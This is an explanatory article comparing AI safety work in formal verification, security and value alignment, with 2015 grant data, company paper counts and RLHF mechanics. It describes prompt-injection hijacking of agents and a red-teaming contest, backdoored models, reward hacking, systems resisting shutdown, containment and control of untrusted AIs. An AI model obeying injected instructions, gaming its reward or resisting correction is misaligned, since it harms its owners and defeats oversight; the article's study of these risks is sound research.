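# How AI safety research is divided between formal verification, security and value alignment

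## The three kinds of research and how to compare them

AI safety researchers study how to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of that harm comes from deliberate misuse and much of the rest from accidents. Most work to prevent accidents falls into three kinds. Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a system satisfies a written requirement, given stated assumptions. Security engineers protect a system against attack and limit what the system or an intruder can access. Researchers in value alignment ("alignment" for short) try to make a system pursue what people want, for instance by training it on human feedback.

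The three kinds of research require different skills, and someone who excels at one may be of little use in another. A company with a hundred safety staff or a charity with ten million dollars therefore has to choose how to divide its staff or money among them. To judge that choice, one has to know which work belongs to which kind, and roughly how much good one more researcher or dollar would do in each.

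### Accidents, misuse and hijacked agents

An AI accident is serious harm caused by an AI system and not intended by anyone who built or ran it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the word in roughly this sense, for cases where a designer wants some task done, perhaps without ever specifying it exactly, and the system does something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The paper attributes accidents to mistakes in design and training. The definition used here allows for any cause, so it also covers harm from a system that careful people built well by the standards of their day.

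*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" only for harm that arises without anyone realising the consequences. It puts AI systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent in a separate category, misalignment. A wider definition of "accident" covers both, because the developers wanted neither. Under the narrow definition, much alignment research would not count as accident prevention, and comparing it with verification and security would make little sense.

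In deliberate misuse, the person running the system wants the harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the system need not malfunction, because it can cause the harm by following its user's instructions exactly. Making the system more obedient therefore doesn't help, though access controls may. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also divides harm by the operator's intent, and describes an accident that looks like misuse. A company instructs an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software, accounts or tools) to reduce cancellations. Guilt-laden messages keep customers from leaving, so the agent escalates until the messages amount to harassment. If a stalker used the same agent to send the same messages on purpose, that would be misuse.

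Public counts of AI harm combine accidents and attacks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) covers 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, where an incident is any event in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. That definition includes attacks as well as malfunctions, so the total is not a count of accidents alone.

The line between security and value alignment blurs when an attacker hijacks an agent that its owner set up for ordinary work. The attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or code repository that the agent will process, and the agent carries them out, perhaps by sending the owner's private data to a stranger. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes a public contest in hijacking agents this way. More than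 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and hijacked every model at least once. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the more capable ones were not consistently harder to hijack.

Harm caused by a hijacked agent is an accident by the definition, because the people who built and ran the agent did not intend it, even though the attacker did. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the subject by intent, with unintended harm under safety and adversaries under security. They show how one can lead to the other with the example of an attacker who takes control of a self-driving car, which is a security breach, and makes it crash, which is a safety failure. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, divide it by who needs protecting. Safety work protects outsiders from the AI system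 and security work protects the system from outsiders, so a hijacked agent that causes harm is a failure of both.

So the harm is an accident, and preventing it is largely a job for security engineers. But some of their other work, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, mainly prevents misuse, because the thief would be the one running the stolen copy.

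### One theorem, three kinds of work

The relation between the three kinds is easiest to see in the form of a verification theorem, which comes from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an article that first appeared in 2015. If the environment satisfies assumption φ (phi), then the system's behaviour satisfies requirement ψ (psi). For a system S and any environment E:

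$$\text{for every } E:\quad \varphi(E) \Rightarrow \psi(S, E)$$

Researchers in formal verification try to prove this statement. A proof covers every environment that satisfies φ, including those nobody thought of, whereas a tester can try only some of them. The proof applies only to the written specification, which is the requirement ψ. It also guarantees nothing for an environment where φ is false, since the implication then holds whatever the system does.

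Russell and colleagues pointed out that a system with a valid proof can therefore still do harm. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, or the system may satisfy the requirement ψ in a way people don't want. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible might empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. Another proof can't solve the second problem, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

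Security engineers deal with people who make φ false on purpose, or who go around the part of the system that the theorem describes. Lin and colleagues illustrate how an adversary differs from bad luck. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to catch random errors. But Eve can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. An assumption that fails by chance once in a million times may be acceptable for safety, but it is worthless against someone who can cause that failure at will.

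Security engineers also limit the damage an AI system could do if it behaves badly, for example by running it in a closed environment or withholding passwords it doesn't need. This is useful even when nobody is attacking the system.

Alignment researchers work on whether ψ is what people want. For most modern AI systems, no written ψ covers everything the system does. Developers train the system on examples and rewards, and it learns a goal or set of habits that nobody wrote down. Alignment therefore also covers whether the learned goal is the one people had in mind. Amodei and colleagues imagined rewarding their cleaning robot for an environment free of messes, and noted that it might disable its own vision so that it would not find any.

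### A delivery robot, three ways

Delivery robots are small vehicles that carry food or parcels along pavements. Engadget's *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* reports that most now drive themselves with cameras, other sensors and GPS, and that human supervisors step in only when necessary. Suppose a maker wants to guarantee ψ, that its robot never enters a crossing on a red light. The assumption φ might have three parts: the signal detector outputs "green" only when the light is green, the brakes work, and only the company's own staff can send the robot commands.

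To prove the theorem, engineers describe the robot's planning software as a set of states and the steps between them. They show that the rule holds in the starting state and that no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails, so the rule holds however long the robot drives. The detector is harder to verify because it is probably a neural network, and nobody has a formal description of what a red light looks like on every street and in all weather. The engineers therefore put the detector's correctness into φ and prove things only about the planner.

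On the evening of 26 October 2026, a robot entered a crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, blamed a technical problem. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the company's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, says that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, and that its light sensor did not work properly. If this is right, φ was false, there was no attacker, and even a correct proof about the planner would not have prevented the injuries.

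An attacker could have caused the same failure. Someone might shine a green lamp at the camera, which makes φ false, or steal a supervisor's password and drive the robot into the road. In the second case the planner no longer controls the robot, so the theorem about the planner doesn't cover what the robot does. Security engineers would check the source of every command, restrict each supervisor's account to a few robots, and cap the robot's speed in hardware. The speed cap would also limit some accidents that don't involve an attacker.

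It may also be hard to write ψ out in full. A robot can obey every traffic light and still stop where it blocks a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement, a complaint Engadget lists. The maker can add a rule about leaving space, and then another about café tables, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that designers could list every such thing in advance. The Tallinn crash may be an example. Aaviksoo also said that the absence of vehicles approaching the robot may have influenced its decision to cross. If so, its working rule was closer to "cross when nothing is about to hit the robot" than to "cross on green", and that rule doesn't account for people standing in a bus that has to brake.

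### Work that straddles the lines

Much research does not fit neatly into one kind. The most workable approach is to classify each project by the failure it is meant to prevent, and to consider its method only when the purpose doesn't settle which kind it belongs to.

Robustness research, which aims to keep a system working in conditions unlike those of its training, is the hardest to place. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) groups rare events and deliberate attacks under robustness, and suggests that training against attacks might also help with rare events. If research is counted by purpose, work on attacks belongs to security engineering, and work on unusual conditions such as darkness or billboards belongs with alignment, because the usual remedy is more training towards the behaviour people want. Placing this work under alignment is imperfect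 and makes alignment's share look somewhat larger than a strict count would.

Robustness work counts as verification when its result is a proof. The standard example is a theorem that a system will give an image the same label if someone changes the image by no more than a fixed small amount. This theorem has the φ–ψ form, where φ is the limit on the change. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that an attacker trying to get a copied image past a copyright filter can rotate it, and then φ is false.

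Interpretability research tries to work out from a model's internal numbers what it computes and why. It counts as alignment when the aim is to find out which goal or habit the model has learned, and it is usually classed there, though Lin and colleagues also list it under safety. Using it to search for a backdoor is security engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock that an adversary has secretly trained to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery.

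Evaluations test what a system does or could do. They never count as verification, which must cover every possible case, because even 250,000 attempts cover only some of them. One successful hijack shows that a model is vulnerable, but a contest with no successful hijacks would not have shown that it was safe. Tests of whether a model does what people want belong to alignment, and attack contests like CAISI's belong to security. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network, don't clearly belong to any of the three kinds, and it seems best to group them with whatever safeguard they inform.

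Two careful people applying these rules could easily disagree about how to classify a fair part of a laboratory's budget, so small differences between shares shouldn't count for much.

### The value of one more unit of effort

Holden Karnofsky developed a way of comparing problems around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, put it into quantitative form in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*. The value of an extra unit of effort, such as a dollar or a year of someone's work, is a product of three factors:

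$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra unit}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{proportional increase in effort}} \times \frac{\text{proportional increase in effort}}{\text{extra unit}}$$

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels everything except the original quantity, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged in a 2016 talk that this step is mathematically trivial. The argument for splitting the quantity this way is that people can estimate the three factors more easily than the whole.

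Some invented numbers show how it works. Say that delivery robots which misread traffic lights injure 1,000 people a year.

- Importance: solving the whole problem would spare 1,000 injuries a year, so each one per cent of it is worth 10.
- Tractability: twice as much effort would solve 10% of the problem.
- Neglectedness: 50 people work on it, so one more is an increase of 2%. If 5,000 people worked on it, one more would be an increase of 0.02%.

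With 50 people already at work, a newcomer adds a fiftieth of a doubling and prevents about 1,000 × 10% × 2% = 2 injuries a year. The figure is a little higher if returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling solves the same share of the problem, because early additions then do more than later ones. In that case the newcomer solves 10% × log₂(51/50), or about 0.29%, and prevents 2.9 injuries a year. With 5,000 people already at work, the same calculation gives 0.03 injuries, about a hundredth as many, even though the robots are just as dangerous and the research is just as hard.

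*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) assumes logarithmic returns to effort and argues that tractability varies less than people think. If each doubling of effort is expected to solve 10% of a typical problem, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about 1,000 times the effort, before anyone could expect to solve a tenth of it. Few solvable problems seem that hard. By this reasoning, the claim that proofs about AI systems are a hundred times less tractable than alignment is a strong one, though it could still be correct. Kwa's exceptions include problems that nobody has a plan for solving, and a sceptic might say this of proofs about the largest neural networks.

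The assumption of smoothly diminishing returns is itself doubtful for some of the work. Half of a proof guarantees nothing, so effort on a single theorem may yield little until it yields everything. (Proofs about separate components do accumulate, which softens this.)

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by 80,000 Hours, also warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. "Prove that the planner never crosses on red" will therefore beat "make AI do what people want" partly because it is defined more narrowly. Neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons. Work on adjacent problems matters too, especially for security, where a whole commercial industry already sells protection for ordinary software. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, then lowers tractability to allow for what people in adjacent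 fields have already tried. An estimate that counts only direct effort without lowering tractability will overrate AI security.

The formula gives the value of the next unit of effort, not the total effort a problem deserves. Cotton-Barratt illustrates this with two gold fields, one with a little gold near the surface and one with a lot that is harder to dig out. The first person should go to the small field and the next ten to the large one. By the same logic, a funder should move effort towards whichever kind of research has the most valuable next unit, until the next unit is equally valuable in all three.

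## The research priorities and grants of 2015

The first grant programme to seek out mainstream academic research on AI safety grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in early January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, brought together AI researchers from universities and companies, along with experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the goal as finding research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) reports 79 participants and three main results: an open letter, a document of research priorities, and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk.

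The signatories of the open letter called for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and described the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". That is close to a definition of alignment, but the letter also lists computer security and formal methods among the fields that would have to contribute. More than 8,600 people signed it in 2015, including Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In the announcement carried by Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), Musk cited the agreement among leading researchers as his reason for donating.

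The research priorities document, attached to the letter, was the paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark. It covers AI's effects on the economy, law and ethics as well as technical work. Russell and colleagues divided the technical work, which they called robustness research, by the way a system can fail:

- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
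- Validity: how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also do unwanted things ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: how to prevent unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control: how to keep meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

The paper places value alignment among the long-term priorities, without its own heading, as the part of validity that deals with very capable systems acting across many domains. Most of what the paper puts under validity and control would now count as alignment.

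### The case for each field

The paper's main evidence that large proofs are possible is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that decides what every other program on a computer may do). Its developers proved that it matches a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. DARPA, the US defence research agency, was already funding more tools of this sort under a programme called HACMS. Russell and colleagues wanted AI systems to run on verified software like seL4, and also thought engineers could verify the design of the AI system itself if it had separate components.

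The advantage of components is that guarantees can be chained. Suppose component A satisfies requirement ψ_A whenever assumption φ_A holds, and component B satisfies ψ_B whenever φ_B holds. If A's guarantee is strong enough to imply B's assumption, then

$$\varphi_A \Rightarrow \psi_A \Rightarrow \varphi_B \Rightarrow \psi_B$$

and the combined system satisfies ψ_B whenever φ_A holds. In the delivery robot, the chain breaks at the signal detector, because nobody has proved the assumption about it that the planner needs.

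Russell and colleagues thought AI systems differed from ordinary software mainly in their environment. A programmer knows what machine a kernel will run on, but a robot's designer knows only part of the world it will move through. They suggested proving that the system acts correctly *given what it knows*. For the delivery robot, the theorem would be that it never enters a crossing while it registers the light as red. This is much easier to prove but also much weaker, since the robot in the Tallinn crash may well have satisfied it.

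Learning makes verification harder still. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the system errs on at most a fraction ε of cases". In the simplest textbook version, a system chooses from a finite set *H* of candidate rules, at least one of which is perfect, and picks a rule that makes no mistakes on *m* random training examples. A bad rule, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of cases, survives all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

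$$m \geq \frac{\ln |H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The usual bound on the number of training examples needed grows with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 22 million. By that bound, developers would need about 22 billion examples to be 99% sure that the network errs on at most one case in a thousand. Sharper bounds can reduce this, but according to the paper in 2015, meaningful guarantees needed prohibitively large samples even in simple settings. The usual bounds also assume that future cases come from the same source as the training examples, and a billboard behind a traffic light can break that assumption.

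The paper's most theoretical worry is about AI systems that modify or replace themselves. Imagine a system that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that works the same way. To trust the successor, it would like to prove that whatever *T* proves is true. Writing □P for "*T* proves P", it needs □P → P for every statement P. But Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, states that

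$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

If a formal system *T* could prove, for every statement P, that P is true whenever *T* proves it, then *T* could prove every P, including the false ones, and its proofs would be worthless. An AI system that uses *T* can verify a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Russell and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone could overcome this, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would have the same problem. The problem arises only for systems that rely on proofs about their successors, and today's leading AI models don't choose their actions that way.

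The paper illustrates validity with a vacuum cleaner that dumps out the dirt it has collected and cleans it up again. That mistake is easy to fix by requiring a clean floor instead of a large quantity of collected dirt. But the paper notes that such mistakes are everywhere in software verification, where engineers commonly find a correct specification harder to write than correct code and cannot prove that the specification is correct.

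Russell and colleagues doubted that anybody could write the specification for very capable systems. Their example was turning an entire body of law into a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome. Even a literal version was far beyond anyone's ability, and it would work badly, because legislators write laws for people who share most of their background values and will interpret the text flexibly. Rewarding a system for good results is also risky, because a sufficiently capable system may manipulate the reward signal. They therefore proposed research on systems that learn values, for instance through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour.

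Many attacks exploit low-level programming errors, so verified software is also harder to break into, but only as far as the proof's assumptions hold. For the long term, Russell and colleagues wrote that if researchers don't solve validity and control, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave outside them, and that it may be easier to design the system and its container together. Security engineers would then be defending against the system as well as outsiders. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document that the institute's staff and volunteers helped to compile, has separate entries under security for software, hardware and psychological containment, for tripwires, and for detecting an intent to deceive.

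Control was partly about cars and weapons, where a person may need to take over quickly, and partly about *corrigible* systems, which don't resist being switched off or corrected. A system pursuing almost any task has some reason to resist, because it can't finish the task if someone switches it off. Russell and colleagues called research on corrigibility "tractable and useful".

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" doesn't compare the tractability of the four fields, rank them, or say what share of funding each should get. It offers its topics as examples and justifies spending on them only in general terms, arguing that a modest chance of very capable AI justifies a modest investment in making it robust, just as a modest chance of fire justifies home insurance. That argument supports all four fields equally, so it doesn't help a funder choose between,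 for example, formal proofs and containment.

### Where the first grants went

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University (CSER, 2015) reported that a majority of Musk's money would go to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. This was the only division announced in advance. The split within technical research depended on who applied and which proposals the reviewers preferred.

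About 300 applicants asked for $105 million. Musk's donation provided $6 million for the first round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the Open Philanthropy Project, then closely linked to GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it had found more good proposals than the $6 million could cover. It also explains that nobody divided the money among research directions in advance because the field was so young that the funders thought it premature to be confident about which directions would matter. They wanted experts from many backgrounds to try different approaches.

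The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round consisted of 32 research projects, worth $4,756,023 together, a $1.5 million policy research centre led by Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and four grants for conferences and education. It is usually summarised as "about $7 million to 37 projects", but the individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. "About $7 million" comes from the July 2015 announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The annual report gives a total of $7.1 million, and the institute's current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The higher figures are close to the $7,186,000 available, so they may describe the budget and not the awards.

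The table below sorts the 37 awards by the failure that each researcher hoped to prevent, using the project summaries the institute published.

| Kind of work | Awards | Total | Share of the money for the three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | 16 | $2,870,788 | 80% |
| Formal verification | 4 | $587,563 | 16% |
| Security engineering | 2 | $148,532 | 4% |
| Outside the three kinds (policy, economics, forecasting, conferences) | 15 | $3,097,947 | – |

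Some of these placements are debatable. Stefano Ermon of Stanford received $250,000 for methods of reasoning about probabilities that come with certificates of accuracy. The award counts as verification here, but Ermon also aimed at general reliability, and moving it to alignment would cut verification's share to 9%. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study how AI traders could destabilise financial markets. His award is outside the three kinds because the work protects markets rather than an AI system. Counting it as security would raise security's share to 9%. Five of the alignment awards, worth $911,049, funded work on unfamiliar conditions or on getting systems to explain themselves. Even without those five, and with Wellman's award counted as security, alignment would have 68% of the money.

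The largest project grant, $342,727, went to Russell, for systems that learn what people want by observing them. This is difficult because people fall short of their own goals. Russell notes in his summary that humanity's failure to cure cancer is not evidence that humanity doesn't care about it. Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 for a related problem, inferring the preferences of people who procrastinate and act on impulse, whereas the standard algorithms assume that everyone chooses optimally. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems guided by what a human operator *would have* decided, so that the operator would not have to approve every step.

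The verification grants went to more conventional projects. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University had built KeYmaera, a tool for proving properties of machines that combine software with physical motion. It had already been used successfully on ACAS X, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, but the analysis took a lot of effort. Platzer received $200,000 to reduce that effort, so that verification would also be worth doing on less important systems. Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 to build software that produces a program for updating beliefs and a proof that the program obeys the laws of probability. At Cambridge, Ramana Kumar received $36,750 to build toy agents that use the partial solutions then known to the Gödelian problem of trusting a successor.

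Bas Steunebrink, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought this last line of work was a dead end. He argued that proofs about self-modifying machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into Löb's theorem anyway. He received $196,650 to study machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep those that hold up in testing. The reviewers funded both sides of this disagreement about tractability.

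In security, Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne received $98,532 for tools that measure how easily an attacker can fool a learning system. Rubinstein treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker wants the change to an input or to the training data that does the most damage, and software can find it by repeatedly computing which small change helps the attack most. Adrian Weller at Cambridge received the other security award, $50,000, for a preliminary study of AI agents that police other AI agents, perhaps by setting traps for them. No award went to building a container, although the paper had proposed it.

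The 80% should not be read as a considered judgement about alignment. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. GiveWell thought this pressure on budgets may have led some strong applicants to withdraw, and may partly explain why deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI, was under-represented. There was still a reasonable argument for favouring alignment. DARPA already funded verified software and a large industry sold computer security, but few funders of any size supported research on how an AI system could learn human values, so a small charity should have funded that neglected area. GiveWell's stated reasons, however, were the quality of the proposals and the wish for breadth.

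The round also gave Cotton-Barratt $119,670 to model the value of an extra unit of effort in AI safety, allowing for diminishing returns and for uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive. Open Philanthropy later judged that some of the round's benefits were indirect, such as prompting AI researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety work and making the subject more respectable.

### What researchers had published by 2019

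Publication counts suggest that AI safety research rose significantly between 2015 and 2019. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They wrote a search query for each of 11 topics and adjusted it until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant.

Interpretability and explainable AI contributed most to that growth. Research on adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to fool a model, also grew strongly. Value alignment grew quickly too, but from a much smaller base, and Juric and colleagues described its "sudden growth from relative obscurity". Papers on reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward without doing what its designers wanted, and on interruptibility, or whether people can safely stop a system, were only starting to appear. Juric and colleagues judged value alignment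 the most important topic in the long term. They argued that a system more capable than people has no incentive to harm them if it shares their goals, while other safeguards can't offer general guarantees against one that doesn't. The counts neither support nor undermine this argument.

The counts don't cover formal verification. Juric and colleagues tried to include verifiability but couldn't write a query that returned mostly relevant papers, so its absence doesn't indicate how much verification research there was. The counts cover security only through adversarial robustness, since the 11 topics didn't include containment or the protection of AI systems from theft.

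The figures are a weak guide even for alignment. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and Juric and colleagues attributed the growth of the leading topics mainly to near-term uses in areas such as medicine and transport. A paper that explains a medical classifier to a doctor may be valuable, but most of the 2015 alignment grantees had other aims. The databases also missed much of the work closest to the 2015 agenda. Researchers often published it on blogs, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received $250,000 in the 2015 round for work on aligning superintelligent systems, had decided to keep most of its research private.

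The counts stop in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models came into wide use and before a handful of AI companies employed many of the people doing this research. The growth since 2015 can't confidently be credited to the letter or the grants, because deep learning was spreading through every branch of AI in the same years and would have produced many papers on explaining and attacking neural networks anyway.

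## What the leading AI companies study, and why

By 2022, much of the work that the 2015 grant-makers had wanted to start was going on inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies trained the largest models, so they were best placed to study them. Their managers, rather than a panel of reviewers, divide the safety effort among alignment, security and verification under commercial pressure. Outsiders have mostly had to infer the division from what the companies publish.

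### Eighty papers, 2022 to 2024

Delaney, Guest and Williams made the most careful attempt to survey the companies' safety research in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024). They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wanted to know which research the companies would do anyway, so that governments and charities could avoid funding the same work.

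They went through the three companies' websites and searched a preprint server for papers with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They kept papers relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, whether by accident or misuse. That left 80 papers published between January 2022 and July 2024, and they put each one in the single category that fitted it best. The last column below shows the kind of work each category belongs to.

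| Category | Papers | Share | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Alignment |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Alignment |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Alignment or security |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Depends on the test |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Alignment |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Alignment |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Verification, in part |
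| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Mostly misuse prevention |
| Model organisms (deliberately misaligned test models) | 1 | 1% | Alignment |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Mixed |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Security |

Alignment accounts for 57 of the 80 papers, or 71%, and would account for 84% if all the robustness papers were counted as alignment. Verification has at most two, since "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs, also includes attempts to define concepts such as agency mathematically and proposals to copy the workings of the human brain. In the 2015 grant round, verification received 16% of the money for the three kinds of research. Shares of money and papers are only roughly comparable, but the fall is large.

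The count gives a paper by two people the same weight as one by fifty. The search also missed relevant work, such as DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, partly because its title contains none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues named secrecy as a main limitation. A company may not publish a safety technique because it also improves the product, or because publishing a defence would help attackers defeat it. They thought robustness was especially likely to be under-counted for the second reason.

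Some of the pattern may also come from one company's tastes. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers, and suggest that the subject's prominence could owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to pressures that all three companies share. (They give that figure as 12 out of 17, although their final tally is 19, so it may predate a correction they made to the data.)

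### The 2025 review, and the security work that nobody counted

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a project of the research firm Arb Research, gives a more recent picture than the 80 papers. It covers the whole field for the year to 30 November 2025, whereas Delaney and colleagues covered three companies. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected more than 3,000 candidate links and kept about 800, up from about 300 the year before. They had searched more thoroughly, but they also thought the field was growing by about 20% a year.

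The reviewers sorted this work into about 70 research agendas. The largest by staff is "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour through repeated rounds of training. They estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on it "in some sense", mostly in the teams that turn a raw model into a product. They listed five outputs for guaranteed safe AI, an approach that combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a checker that certifies what a system does.

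The two figures can't be compared directly, because one counts people and the other counts papers and posts. The reviewers listed only 18 outputs for training-based iterative alignment, despite its 500 people, and 44 for a single interpretability technique called sparse coding. The number of outputs is a poor guide to staffing, so five outputs on guaranteed safe AI could come from ten people or a hundred.

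It's also doubtful that all 500 people are doing safety research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the documentary *The AI Doc* that fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, while more than 20,000 work on building artificial general intelligence. Both estimates could be about right if most people in iterative alignment are product staff whose work also makes models better behaved. Alignment's share depends heavily on whether this work counts as safety research. Without the 31 papers on human feedback, alignment has 26 of the remaining 49 papers, or 53%, which is still far more than verification but no longer nearly the whole field.

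Both counts deliberately leave out most security research. Delaney and colleagues excluded techniques that make models harder to steal, which they classed as governance. The 2025 reviewers excluded work on hardening data centres against state hackers and on automated cybersecurity. But they included 22 outputs on control, meaning methods that keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to, and six on safeguards around a model, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests.

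The leading AI companies also do security work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes safeguards against the company's own models, including security for model weights, sandboxes (closed environments for running a model), reviews of proposed code changes, and classifiers that block suspicious actions. Much of this is engineering that nobody would write up as a paper, so a count of papers doesn't measure how much a company spends on security.

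The published record is good evidence that the companies do far more alignment research than verification research, since researchers usually have no reason to hide a proof. It is very weak evidence of how the companies divide their work between alignment and security. Anyone making a fuller estimate would also have to decide how much of a company's ordinary security work to count, because the same staff protect model weights, customer data and the payroll.

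### How training from human feedback works

The largest category in the 2024 count grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed as a safety method. One of them was Paul Christiano, a grantee from the 2015 round. In their 2017 demonstration, people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements, so nobody had to specify the movement in writing.

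For a chatbot, the process starts with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If asked how to remove a coffee stain, such a model may continue with five more questions about stains, because web pages often contain lists of questions. Developers usually first train it on examples of good answers written by people. The feedback stage that follows has three steps.

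1. *Collect comparisons.* The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks which is better.
2. *Train a reward model.* This second model learns to give each answer a score *r*, such that better-liked answers score higher.
3. *Train the chatbot against the scores.* The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

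In the second step, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, but the person preferred A. The formula gave that choice a probability of only 27%, so training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores end at 1 and 0, the probability rises to 73%. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to predict what people will like, even for answers no one has seen.

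The third step needs a brake, because a chatbot that cared only about the score would drift into strange text that happens to fool the reward model. Developers therefore charge a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model, π the new one and β the size of the penalty, the algorithm tries to maximise the average value of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

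where *x* is the request and *y* the answer. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

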